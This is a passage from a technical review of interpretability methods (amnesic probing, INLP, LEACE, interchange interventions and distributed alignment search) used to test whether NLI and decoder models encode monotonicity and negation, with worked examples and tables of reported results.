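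Merrill, Wu and colleagues think conclusions matter more than repetition. An explanation can make its conclusion easier to process, which reduces the effort of stating it. If this reduction outweighs the penalty for redundancy, entailed sentences become more likely, as observed. When they instead adjusted the test for speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, it still worked only in reverse. The account is incomplete because the test's original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but few people would say one after the other.

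These results show that next-word probabilities carry some information about entailment, but part of it could come from shared topics and wording. None of the specially built test sentences changes a phrase under negation. Pairs like those in MoNLI would be a better test. Adding "not" to both sentences should reverse which direction scores higher if the score reflects entailment, but leave the order unchanged if it reflects mostly topic and wording.

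## Does removing monotonicity from a model's vectors change its answers?

Removing monotonicity hardly changed models' answers in the only experiment that appears to have tried it. In 2023, Rozanova and colleagues erased monotonicity from the final vectors of several NLI models, and the accuracy of the best ones stayed almost the same. However, one of those models also kept nearly all its accuracy when they erased the correct answer itself. The erasure had evidently missed information the model was using, so we can't conclude from the experiment that these models ignore monotonicity.

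### Amnesic probing step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a way to find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. They remove the property from the model's vectors and check whether the model gets worse at its task:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the probe's direction.
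3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.
4. Feed the edited vectors to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

The first three steps make up iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove gender from word vectors. If a probe has the weight vector **w**, the edited version of a vector **x** is

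**x**′ = **x** − (**w** · **x** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

Now **w** · **x**′ = 0 for every input, so the old probe gives them all the same score. Each new probe's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. After *n* rounds, the whole edit amounts to multiplying by

P = I − (R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where I leaves a vector unchanged and Rᵢ keeps only its component along the *i*th probe's direction.

In this invented example, four vectors with three entries encode the marking of a position and the lexical relation.

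| Marking | New term | Original vector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upward | more general | (7, 1, 0) | (4, −3, 0) | (4, −3, 0) |
| upward | more specific | (5, 15, 5) | (−4, 3, 5) | (−4, 3, 0) |
| downward | more general | (1, −7, 0) | (4, −3, 0) | (4, −3, 0) |
| downward | more specific | (−13, −9, −5) | (−4, 3, −5) | (−4, 3, 0) |

The probe that separates upward from downward with the widest margin has **w** = (3, 4, 0). For the first vector, **w** · **x** and ‖**w**‖² are both 25, so the edit subtracts **w** once and leaves (4, −3, 0). A second probe can still classify three of the four vectors correctly using the third entry, so round 2 removes that direction too.

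Each upward vector is now identical to a downward one, but the first entry still shows whether the new term is more general. Natural logic requires opposite labels for the two vectors in each pair. A classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets exactly half of the answers right.

Any edit can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the model the correct values of the erased property and retrained the layers that follow the edit. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

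They removed information from BERT's final vectors and tested how well the vectors still predicted words. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at about 94%. They concluded that BERT does not use this property at that point in the network, but the NLI experiment casts doubt on that kind of conclusion.

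### Removing what the answer depends on

In NLI-XY, monotonicity and the lexical relation together determine the correct label, so a model that reasons correctly should become less accurate when it loses either. Rozanova and colleagues edited the final-layer CLS vector and passed it to the model's own classifier. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three versions of RoBERTa.

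| Information removed | MultiNLI, then HELP | MultiNLI, then labelling contexts, then HELP | MultiNLI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| monotonicity | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| lexical relation | +0.06 | +0.11 | +8.99 |
| both together | +0.32 | −1.67 | −2.27 |
| correct label | −1.57 | −16.53 | +0.10 |

Removing monotonicity from the first model's vectors lowered the monotonicity probe's accuracy from 87.65% to 41.4%, which is below chance. The model's own accuracy, about 80%, changed by 0.09 points, or roughly five test examples.

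Removing monotonicity lowered the accuracy of the two BERT models more, by 2.4 and 6.3 points. But they answered fewer than half of the examples correctly even before this, and at least one of them may be faulty. Removing the label had no effect on either, probably because the label probes were already so inaccurate that INLP had nothing to remove.

The label row matters most. After the removal, the label probe on the first model scored only 40.6%, so by the usual standard, information about the correct label was gone. Yet the model's classifier still got about 78% of the answers right from the same edited vectors, compared with roughly 60% for always answering "non-entailment". A classifier can't recover information that its input lacks, so the edited vectors must still have contained information about the label.

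If removing a property does not hurt a model's performance, either the model does not use the property or the removal missed the part it uses. The first explanation makes no sense for the label, because the classifier's job is to output it, so the removal must have missed label information that the classifier uses. The same procedure could just as easily have missed the monotonicity information that the classifier uses.

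In the second model, by contrast, removing the label cut accuracy to 63.7%, close to what a constant answer would score. INLP can therefore find directions that this classifier depends on, so the zero change in accuracy from removing monotonicity is somewhat more informative here.

Looking only for drops in accuracy can also miss an effect. Removing the lexical relation from the vectors of the model trained only on MultiNLI raised its accuracy by 9 points. This model tends to treat every context as upward monotone, so its classifier was probably using the relation in a way that lowered accuracy. Accuracy also stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed, but the NLI study reports only accuracy.

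### Did INLP remove too little?

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the vectors may still contain the information INLP was meant to remove. Monotonicity has two labels and the lexical relation three, so each round of INLP removes only a few directions from a vector with 1,024 entries. Removing a few random directions never hurt the models either, so the random control could not distinguish useful directions from useless ones.

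The number of directions can't be the whole explanation. Removing a two-valued label from a vector of the same size lowered the second model's score by 16.5 points. Elazar and colleagues also found an effect for a two-valued property, whether a word is a determiner. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy on masked words from 57.0% to 51.0%, while accuracy stayed at or above 56% in all the random controls.

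Redundancy is a better explanation, but it assumes that some copies of the property remain that the probes can't detect. INLP keeps going until new probes fail, so it should find extra linear copies, as round 2 did in the example. The probes may have missed some because they trained on only a few thousand examples, whereas the model's classifier learned from several hundred thousand. Or the remaining copies may be non-linear.

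The researchers write that they set aside non-linear information because the model's final classification layer is linear and can't use it. But a linear classifier for the label is also a linear probe for it. If the classifier were linear, its 78% would mean that INLP had stopped while a good linear probe still existed.

### The standard classifiers are not linear

The names of the models match those in the software library of Hugging Face, a company that distributes many open models. The library's documentation describes its RoBERTa classifier as a linear layer on top of a pooled vector, which may explain the mistake. The code, reproduced in the forum question *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, has two layers with a non-linear function between them:

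scores = W₂ tanh(W₁**h** + **b₁**) + **b₂**

Here **h** is the final-layer CLS vector, which the researchers edited. BERT's standard classifier has the same form. Its input is the pooled vector, which Hugging Face describes as the first token's final hidden state after a linear layer and a tanh. The claim of linearity would hold only if the researchers had edited the vector after the tanh, but they describe the edited vector as the CLS token of the final layer.

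The classifier can therefore use information that no linear probe detects, such as the product *m* × *r* when the vector contains *m* and *r* separately.

INLP can leave a lot of non-linear information behind. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. RoBERTa's classifier also has one hidden layer, so it may be able to use monotonicity information that INLP leaves behind.

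This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the model encodes the label non-linearly. Training a probe with a hidden layer on the edited vectors would help settle the question. Another option is to edit the vector after the tanh, where only a linear layer remains, but the answers might still reveal the erased property. Models trained on MultiNLI choose among three labels, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that when a linear classifier chooses among more than two, its predictions can reveal a property that linear probes could not recover from its input.

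A simpler explanation for the monotonicity result may be that earlier layers had already used monotonicity to work out the label. This could explain the near-zero changes from removing each feature alone, but not those from removing both features together or the label, since the two features together determine the answer, as does the label.

Erasing monotonicity from an earlier layer would be a better test, although later layers can recover the erased information. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

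### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing. They keep the directions that the probes found and delete everything else:

**x** − P**x** = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)**x**

They then add the directions one round at a time and measure how quickly the model's accuracy returns. Accuracy rose steeply with the directions for the correct label and with those for the two features together, and almost as steeply with those for the lexical relation. It rose hardly faster with the monotonicity directions than with random directions.

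Results from the random control varied too much for a single draw to be a good baseline. Three random directions sometimes restored a model's original accuracy and sometimes left it far lower. For RoBERTa trained only on MultiNLI, the original accuracy was 57%, which a model can match by always giving the same answer, so restoring it means little. For the HELP-trained model, it was 80%, and restoring that with three random directions would suggest that information about the label is spread widely through the vector.

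Keeping only monotonicity should not help even a model that follows natural logic perfectly, so the weak result is not evidence that the model doesn't use monotonicity. If the kept directions contained a perfect marking of monotonicity and nothing else, the right answer would still depend on the lexical relation. The best strategy would be to answer "non-entailment" every time, which would score about 60%.

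The same is true of the lexical relation, so its steep rise is the more surprising result. If accuracy rose well above 60%, the lexical relation's directions must also have contained information about monotonicity or the label. A fairer test would start with these directions and check whether adding the monotonicity directions helps more than adding random ones. The result for the two features together comes closest to this test, but it does not separate their contributions.

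### Later erasure methods

INLP often removes more information than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which removes the difference between the classes' average vectors in a single step. In tests on gender, mean projection did about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other information less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. For a property with two values, that requires removing at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. LEACE chooses the edit that changes the vectors least:

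r(**x**) = **x** − W⁺QW(**x** − **μ**)

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, Q picks out the part correlated with the property, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and **μ** is the average vector.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the original BERT study with all three methods. These are the results for detailed parts of speech, where BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%:

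| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| INLP, repeated | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the repeated run, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so by the method's rule it gave no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The two newer methods gave clear evidence that it does. For coarse parts of speech, mean projection removed only 12 of the vector's 768 dimensions and still lowered accuracy by 7 points, while random removal had almost no effect. This is further evidence that the small number of directions removed does not explain the NLI result.

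The newer methods also make it practical to erase a property at every layer, so that later layers can't easily restore it. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, which raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. An older method raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech. No one appears to have applied this procedure to monotonicity.

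#### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even a perfect linear erasure of monotonicity may not change the model's answer. In the invented example, the average upward vector is (6, 8, 2.5) and the average downward vector is (−6, −8, −2.5). Mean projection removes the direction of their difference, (12, 16, 5).

| Marking | New term | Correct label | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| upward | more general | entailment | (4.2, −2.8, −1.2) |
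| upward | more specific | neutral | (−4.2, 2.8, 1.2) |
| downward | more general | neutral | (3.8, −3.2, 1.2) |
| downward | more specific | entailment | (−3.8, 3.2, −1.2) |

Both markings now have the same average, (0, 0, 0). But the third entry is negative for every entailment and positive for every neutral pair, so a classifier could still get all four right, compared with only two after INLP. For the same vectors, the results would suggest that the model ignores monotonicity under this method and depends on it under INLP.

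The marking has not fully disappeared either. A positive first entry means "upward" among the entailments and "downward" among the neutral pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns about this kind of leak, in which a property erased from the data as a whole can still be read within each class of the main task.

Non-linear erasure might close such gaps. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a non-linear probe to edit each vector. But *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can both hide a property from every non-linear classifier and keep the rest of the vector intact.

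#### Erasing a value or reversing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, criticise removal as a method. They edited BERT's information about whether a subject is singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. On a scale where 1 means the edit fully achieved its aim, the removal method INLP scored 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push a vector towards the opposite value, scored 1.00.

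They suspect that the difference arises because every English noun has a grammatical number. A vector with its number erased corresponds to no real sentence, so neither the model nor the checking probes have processed anything like it. INLP's low score may therefore be partly due to the probes being unreliable on such vectors, rather than to incomplete removal.

Removing monotonicity raises the same problem, because every position has a marking and natural logic does not define what a model should answer without one. Reversing the marking gives a definite prediction, which is that entailment and neutral should swap.

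## Does swapping logical information between sentences change a model's answers as logic predicts?

In some models it does, at least for simple negation. When researchers copied part of a hidden state from one sentence to another, a BERT model's answers on MoNLI changed as natural logic predicts. Researchers have had similar success with negation in two small decoder-only models. The evidence for other operators is more limited. A 2021 study covers "every", "some" and "no", but its predictions held only on parts of the data.

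### What a swap should do

Geiger and colleagues wrote a short algorithm that labels every MoNLI pair correctly:

1. Find the lexical relation between the two substituted words.
2. If the example contains "not", reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result runs from specific to general, and "neutral" otherwise.

In the earlier notation, the answer is *m* × *r*, where *m* is −1 if the example contains "not". A model could give the same answers without storing *r*, for instance by memorising word pairs. But if it follows the algorithm, changing only the stored *r* must change the answer.

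An interchange intervention tests this. The researchers run the model on one example, the source, and save the vector at a chosen location. They then run it on another example, the base, and replace the vector at that location with the saved one before the later layers run. If the location stores *r*, the answer should be the base's *m* times the source's *r*.

In the paper's example, the base contains "not", so its *m* is −1, and replaces "trees" with "elms", so its *r* is also −1. The correct answer is therefore entailment. The source replaces "pugs" with "dogs", so its *r* is +1. When the source's *r* is swapped into the base, the model should compute −1 × +1 and answer "neutral".

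The prediction is more informative for some sources than others, because the vector might contain the source's final answer instead of its lexical relation. The table compares these two possibilities for the same base.

| Source | Source's own answer | Predicted answer if the vector carries the relation | Predicted answer if it carries the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pugs → dogs, without "not" | entailment | neutral | entailment |
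| dogs → pugs, without "not" | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| pugs → dogs, with "not" | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| dogs → pugs, with "not" | entailment | entailment | entailment |

Only sources without "not" can distinguish the two, because the base contains "not". A location that the model ignores could also produce a false positive. Swapping there never changes a correct answer, and the algorithm predicts no change whenever the base and source have the same *r*, which is the case for half of all swaps in MoNLI.

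### Seven million swaps at one location

Geiger and colleagues first probed for the relation *r* in a BERT model they had trained on SNLI and on negated MoNLI pairs. The probes recovered *r* with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 locations, and the final answer at 32. The exceptions were all at the CLS token in the first four layers.

These scores do little to narrow the search. The researchers also trained and tested the probes on the same examples, all of MoNLI, so a probe could have memorised the relation for each word pair. Their control task would not expose this, because it gave random labels to individual inputs.

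Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps. The researchers therefore tried a random selection of pairs at each location and chose the most promising location, the substituted word of the hypothesis at layer 3. They then ran a swap there for every ordered pair of MoNLI's 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps.

They then looked for subsets of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the algorithm predicts. Each subset had to include at least one swap that changed the answer, which rules out locations that don't affect the model's answers. They found separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of lexical entailment and negation.

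#### What could "partially embeds" mean?

The largest subset has under 4% of MoNLI's examples and 13 of its 69 hyponyms. The swaps within it are about 0.13% of those the researchers ran. Subset size is a poor measure of how often the algorithm was right overall, because two examples can't be in the same subset if even one swap between them fails. If 95% of all swaps had matched the algorithm and the failures were scattered at random, the largest subset without a failure would still have only about 86 examples.

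The comparison with chance is also hard to interpret. Geiger and colleagues calculate that if each pair of examples had a 50% chance of matching, the expected number of consistent subsets of any given size above 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. This assumes that swaps are independent, but examples with the same words have similar vectors, so their swaps tend to succeed or fail together. Large consistent subsets are therefore more likely than they calculated.

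The researchers also chose the subsets after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to predict how new sentences with the same 13 hyponyms behave. Only a subset that mixes sentences with and without "not" can support the algorithm over the simpler idea that the vector carries the answer.

Even if the subsets are not an accident of the search, the model may have learned the algorithm for some words and something else for the rest. Or it may follow the algorithm everywhere but store the relation at different locations for different examples, or in only part of a vector. Swapping whole vectors at one location would then fail for many examples even though the model follows the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues raise these last two possibilities.

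### Sentences with several quantifiers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to a dataset called MQNLI. Each sentence in it has one quantifier before the subject and another before the object, chosen from "every", "not every", "some" and "no". Sentences may also contain adjectives, an adverb and "does not". A natural logic program labels each pair of sentences by working out the relation between corresponding words, then between larger and larger phrases.

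BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network. But the training data included labels for smaller phrases as well as whole sentences, so the researchers had trained BERT on the intermediate relations they later looked for. When they removed the labelled phrases, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%.

A swap in this dataset can test monotonicity directly. For example, the invented premise "Every baker eats some bread" entails the hypothesis "Every angry baker eats some bread", because the subject becomes more specific and "every" reverses the direction of entailment. If we replace the relation between the two subjects with one from a pair in which the subject becomes more general, the answer should change from entailment to neutral.

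For each phrase in the program's tree and each candidate location in the model, the researchers ran a million swaps among 1,000 examples that the model had labelled correctly. For almost every phrase, BERT had a sizeable subset of examples on which every swap gave the same answer as the program, while the recurrent network's subsets were much smaller. The best location for the object phrase was at layer 4, above the premise's adjective.

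This is the best evidence from swaps that a model combines lexical relations with the effects of several operators. But it raises the same doubts about subsets chosen after the fact, and each test covers only one phrase, so it does not show that BERT carries out the whole chain of steps on any one example.

#### Why probes and swaps disagree

Probes found the relation between the two object phrases at nearly all the locations tested, while swaps worked at only a few. Geiger and colleagues showed how this can happen with a tiny network that adds three numbers. One of its hidden units contains the sum of the first two numbers, and another contains the sum of all three. The output depends only on the second of these units. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output.

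Their quantifier probes targeted the property closest to monotonicity, which is how a pair of quantifiers affects the relations between their arguments. Selectivity was close to zero, because there are so few quantifier pairs that a probe can easily memorise random labels for them. The model may still have encoded this information, but the control task could not distinguish a probe that read it from one that memorised the labels.

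### Learning which part of a vector to swap

Swapping a whole vector can fail because it transfers too much. If a word's vector encodes both the lexical relation and the presence of "not", copying it can change *r* and *m* together, and the two changes cancel out. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace (a set of directions in the vector) and swaps only the part of the vector within it.

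If **b** is the base's vector and **s** is the source's, the model continues with

**b**′ = **b** + BBᵀ(**s** − **b**)

The columns of B are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Multiplying the difference by BBᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace.

In this invented example, the vectors have two entries. The relation lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the marking lies along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6).

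| Case | Vector | *r* | *m* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: trees → elms, with "not" | (−7, −1) | −1 | −1 | entailment |
| Source: pugs → dogs, without "not" | (7, 1) | +1 | +1 | entailment |
| After swapping the whole vector | (7, 1) | +1 | +1 | entailment |
| After swapping only the relation's direction | (−1, 7) | +1 | −1 | neutral |

The difference between the two vectors is (14, 2), and its component along the relation's direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 10. Adding 10 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base gives (−1, 7), which has the source's relation and the base's marking. Swapping a single entry would not do this. For example, swapping only the second entry gives (−7, 1), whose component along the relation's direction is still negative.

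To find the subspace, DAS computes the algorithm's predicted answer for each swap, then adjusts B by gradient descent so that the model gives that answer as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy (swap accuracy for short), is the share of swaps for which the model gives the predicted answer.

#### Results on MoNLI

The 2023 study searched only the CLS vector of a BERT model that labels all of MoNLI correctly. The ranges below cover three subspace sizes, from 64 to 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions.

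| Information swapped | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation and lexical relation | 65–67% | 96–100% | 86–92% |
| lexical relation alone | 88–91% | 100% | 97–100% |
| identity of one substituted word | 88–89% | 93–96% | 88–93% |

At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for negation and another 256 for the relation, every swap gave the predicted answer. This is rule-like use as defined earlier, and it is the closest any MoNLI result comes to swapping the marking itself. However, the negation variable represents only whether the example contains "not", which always matches the marking on MoNLI.

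The scores were also measured on the same swaps used to find the subspaces, and they are the best of three runs. A rotation of a 768-dimensional vector has 294,528 free parameters, and the search for the two variables together used 24,000 training examples. Swaps with new word pairs would be a much better test.

Even a perfectly successful swap can leave open what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace for the lexical relation at layer 9 and found that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each substituted word, with a swap accuracy of 97–98%. The subspace was therefore closer to a record of the two words, such as "pugs" and "dogs", than to a representation of the relation between them, which later layers could work out from the words. When they ran the same check on a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, the subspace for "these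 two are the same" did not split in this way.

### Negation in two decoder-only models

Doan and colleagues applied DAS to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini without training either model on the task. Their study tests negation, not monotonicity, because it never replaces a word with a more general or more specific one. In a typical prompt, the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim is "John visited PlaceA", and the model has to answer whether the claim is true, false or unknown.

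They propose that the models compute

answer = match × assumption polarity × claim polarity

"Match" is 1 if the assumption and claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. "Polarity" here is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of +1 means true, −1 false and 0 unknown. The product of the two polarities, called relative polarity, resembles *m* × *r* in natural logic, because changing one sign reverses the answer and changing both leaves it unchanged.

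#### Which models can do the task?

Doan and colleagues tested seven models under three conditions: one matching assumption, one assumption about a different event, and three assumptions of which one matched. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Matching event | Different event | Three assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
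| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

The last two models, Qwen and Phi, answered "true" to almost everything. In Qwen, adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption shifted the balance between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant assumption. The ratio for Phi was 15. Both models were therefore responding to the negation in the matching assumption, not just to the presence of "not" somewhere in the prompt.

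#### Telling the variables apart

A swap that reverses the answer might have transferred the claim's polarity, the assumption's polarity, or the source's answer. The researchers therefore chose sources for which these possibilities lead to different predictions. In the table, the events match and both base sentences are affirmative, so the base's answer is "true".

| Source assumption | Source claim | Source's answer | After swapping claim polarity | After swapping assumption polarity | After swapping relative polarity |
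|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| affirmative | negated | false | false | true | false |
| negated | negated | true | false | false | true |
| negated | affirmative | false | true | false | false |

A subspace for claim polarity must produce every answer in the fourth column. The last column is always the same as the source's own answer, so when the events match, relative polarity cannot be distinguished from the decision "true" or "false". Doan and colleagues acknowledge this.

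Each 64-dimensional subspace was trained on 700 events and tested on 150 others. The main score is accuracy on the hardest control, because an average could be high despite a failure on one control. These are the scores at the best layers for the claim's last token and for the token just before the model answers.

| Variable | Qwen, end of claim | Phi, end of claim | Qwen, before answer | Phi, before answer |
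|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim polarity | 88.1% | 77.0% | 13.3% | 52.4% |
| assumption polarity | 70.2% | 68.3% | 15.3% | 41.7% |
| relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| match | 90.7% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 68.9% |

The two separate polarities are easiest to identify at the end of the claim and much harder by the time the model answers, but relative polarity remains almost perfectly identifiable. One would expect this if the models combine the two polarities into a decision and then pass on only the result.

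The models' accuracy also depends on these subspaces. Replacing the claim-polarity part of the vector with values from random examples lowered accuracy by 44 points more in Qwen, and 36 points more in Phi, than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size.

#### Swapping two variables at once

To test whether match and relative polarity work together, Doan and colleagues started from prompts whose answer was "unknown" because the events did not match. They copied a match from one source and the relative polarity from another. When the required answer was "false", Qwen gave it 92.3% of the time with both swaps, compared with 0.7% for the better single swap. When it was "true", the figures were 98.5% and 2.8%. For Phi, the figures with both swaps were 62.8% for "false" and 92.3% for "true".

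A further test makes this result harder to interpret. The researchers took a base with matching events and copied relative polarity from a source whose events did not match. Almost any such swap reversed the answer, whether or not it should have. When the source had the opposite value, the answer reversed over 99% of the time, as predicted. When it had the same value, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1–13.5% of cases.

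The training data may be partly responsible. For matching bases, all the non-matching training sources had the opposite relative polarity, so DAS could fit them by always reversing the answer. The models may also skip computing relative polarity when the events differ, since the answer is then "unknown" anyway. In either case, the subspace does not represent relative polarity the same way in every context. The joint test also took relative polarity from non-matching sources.

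The subspaces transferred much better to other wordings. The researchers had trained them only on "did not", but swapping relative polarity into sentences with "never", "failed to" or "it is not the case that" gave the predicted answer at least 98.3% of the time. On 620 examples from MultiNLI, swaps just before the answer put "true" and "false" in the predicted order in 84% to 95% of cases.

The formula does not extend to quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the two sentences have different subjects, so the formula gives "unknown". The correct answer requires inferring that "no one" includes John, which is closer to a downward inference.

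### Can a swap work by a route the model does not use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that it can. Their example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with *x* but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

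| Case | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, *x* = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source, *x* = 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| After swapping the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| After swapping along the diagonal between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap gives exactly the predicted output, but the third unit still contains the base's value. The swap uses information from a unit that doesn't affect the network's output to activate a normally inactive unit. DAS selects directions by whether they produce the right output, so it could select this one.

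Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, in a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. Using DAS, they found a direction in one feed-forward layer along which swapping activations reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. Swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name.

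They think this is less likely in the hidden states that pass from layer to layer, since everything the model has computed for a token goes through them. Removing the part that the relevant attention heads ignore from a direction DAS found there made little difference. The MoNLI study and Doan and colleagues both swap this kind of vector, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because later layers can still bring in information from other tokens.

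#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that the test for illusions can reject genuine directions. They apply the test to the third unit of the copying network. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of the correct 5.

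This counterexample depends on the scale of the remainder. If we first stretch the remainder to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. But the suspicious direction also falls short of 5 without the stretching and reaches it with it, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues point out that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would exchange the directions' roles.

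The reply is more persuasive about the evidence from GPT-2. The suspicious direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. In the hidden states between layers, they changed the choice in about 70% of swaps. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the final choice, because several such components together would change it.

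Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual knowledge, because it fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. They insist on separate training and test examples. By that standard, the MoNLI scores from 2023 are also weak evidence, weaker than Doan and colleagues' scores.

#### How flexible may the search be?

The more freedom researchers have in searching for a match between a model and an algorithm, the less the match means. *Parasite Features* (2026) contrasts a strict definition, which ties each variable of the algorithm to a set of neurons, with looser ones that let the network encode the variable in a hidden form. DAS uses one of the looser definitions, but it can only rotate a vector before swapping part of it.

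*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines what happens without that restriction. It proves that some map between a network and an algorithm always exists if the map may be complicated enough. In its experiments, flexible non-linear maps made networks appear to follow algorithms for tasks the networks could not do. Perfect swap accuracy with such a map would therefore not be evidence about how the model handles monotonicity, because the map, like a powerful probe, can perform the computation that researchers credit to the model.

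Restricting the search to rotations makes accidental matches less likely, but they can still occur when the vectors are large. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the task of comparing objects. DAS could not improve the swap accuracy when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were far larger than the 16-number input. An equivalent check for MoNLI would run the same search on a BERT model that has not learned the task and measure how far its swap accuracy stays below 100%.
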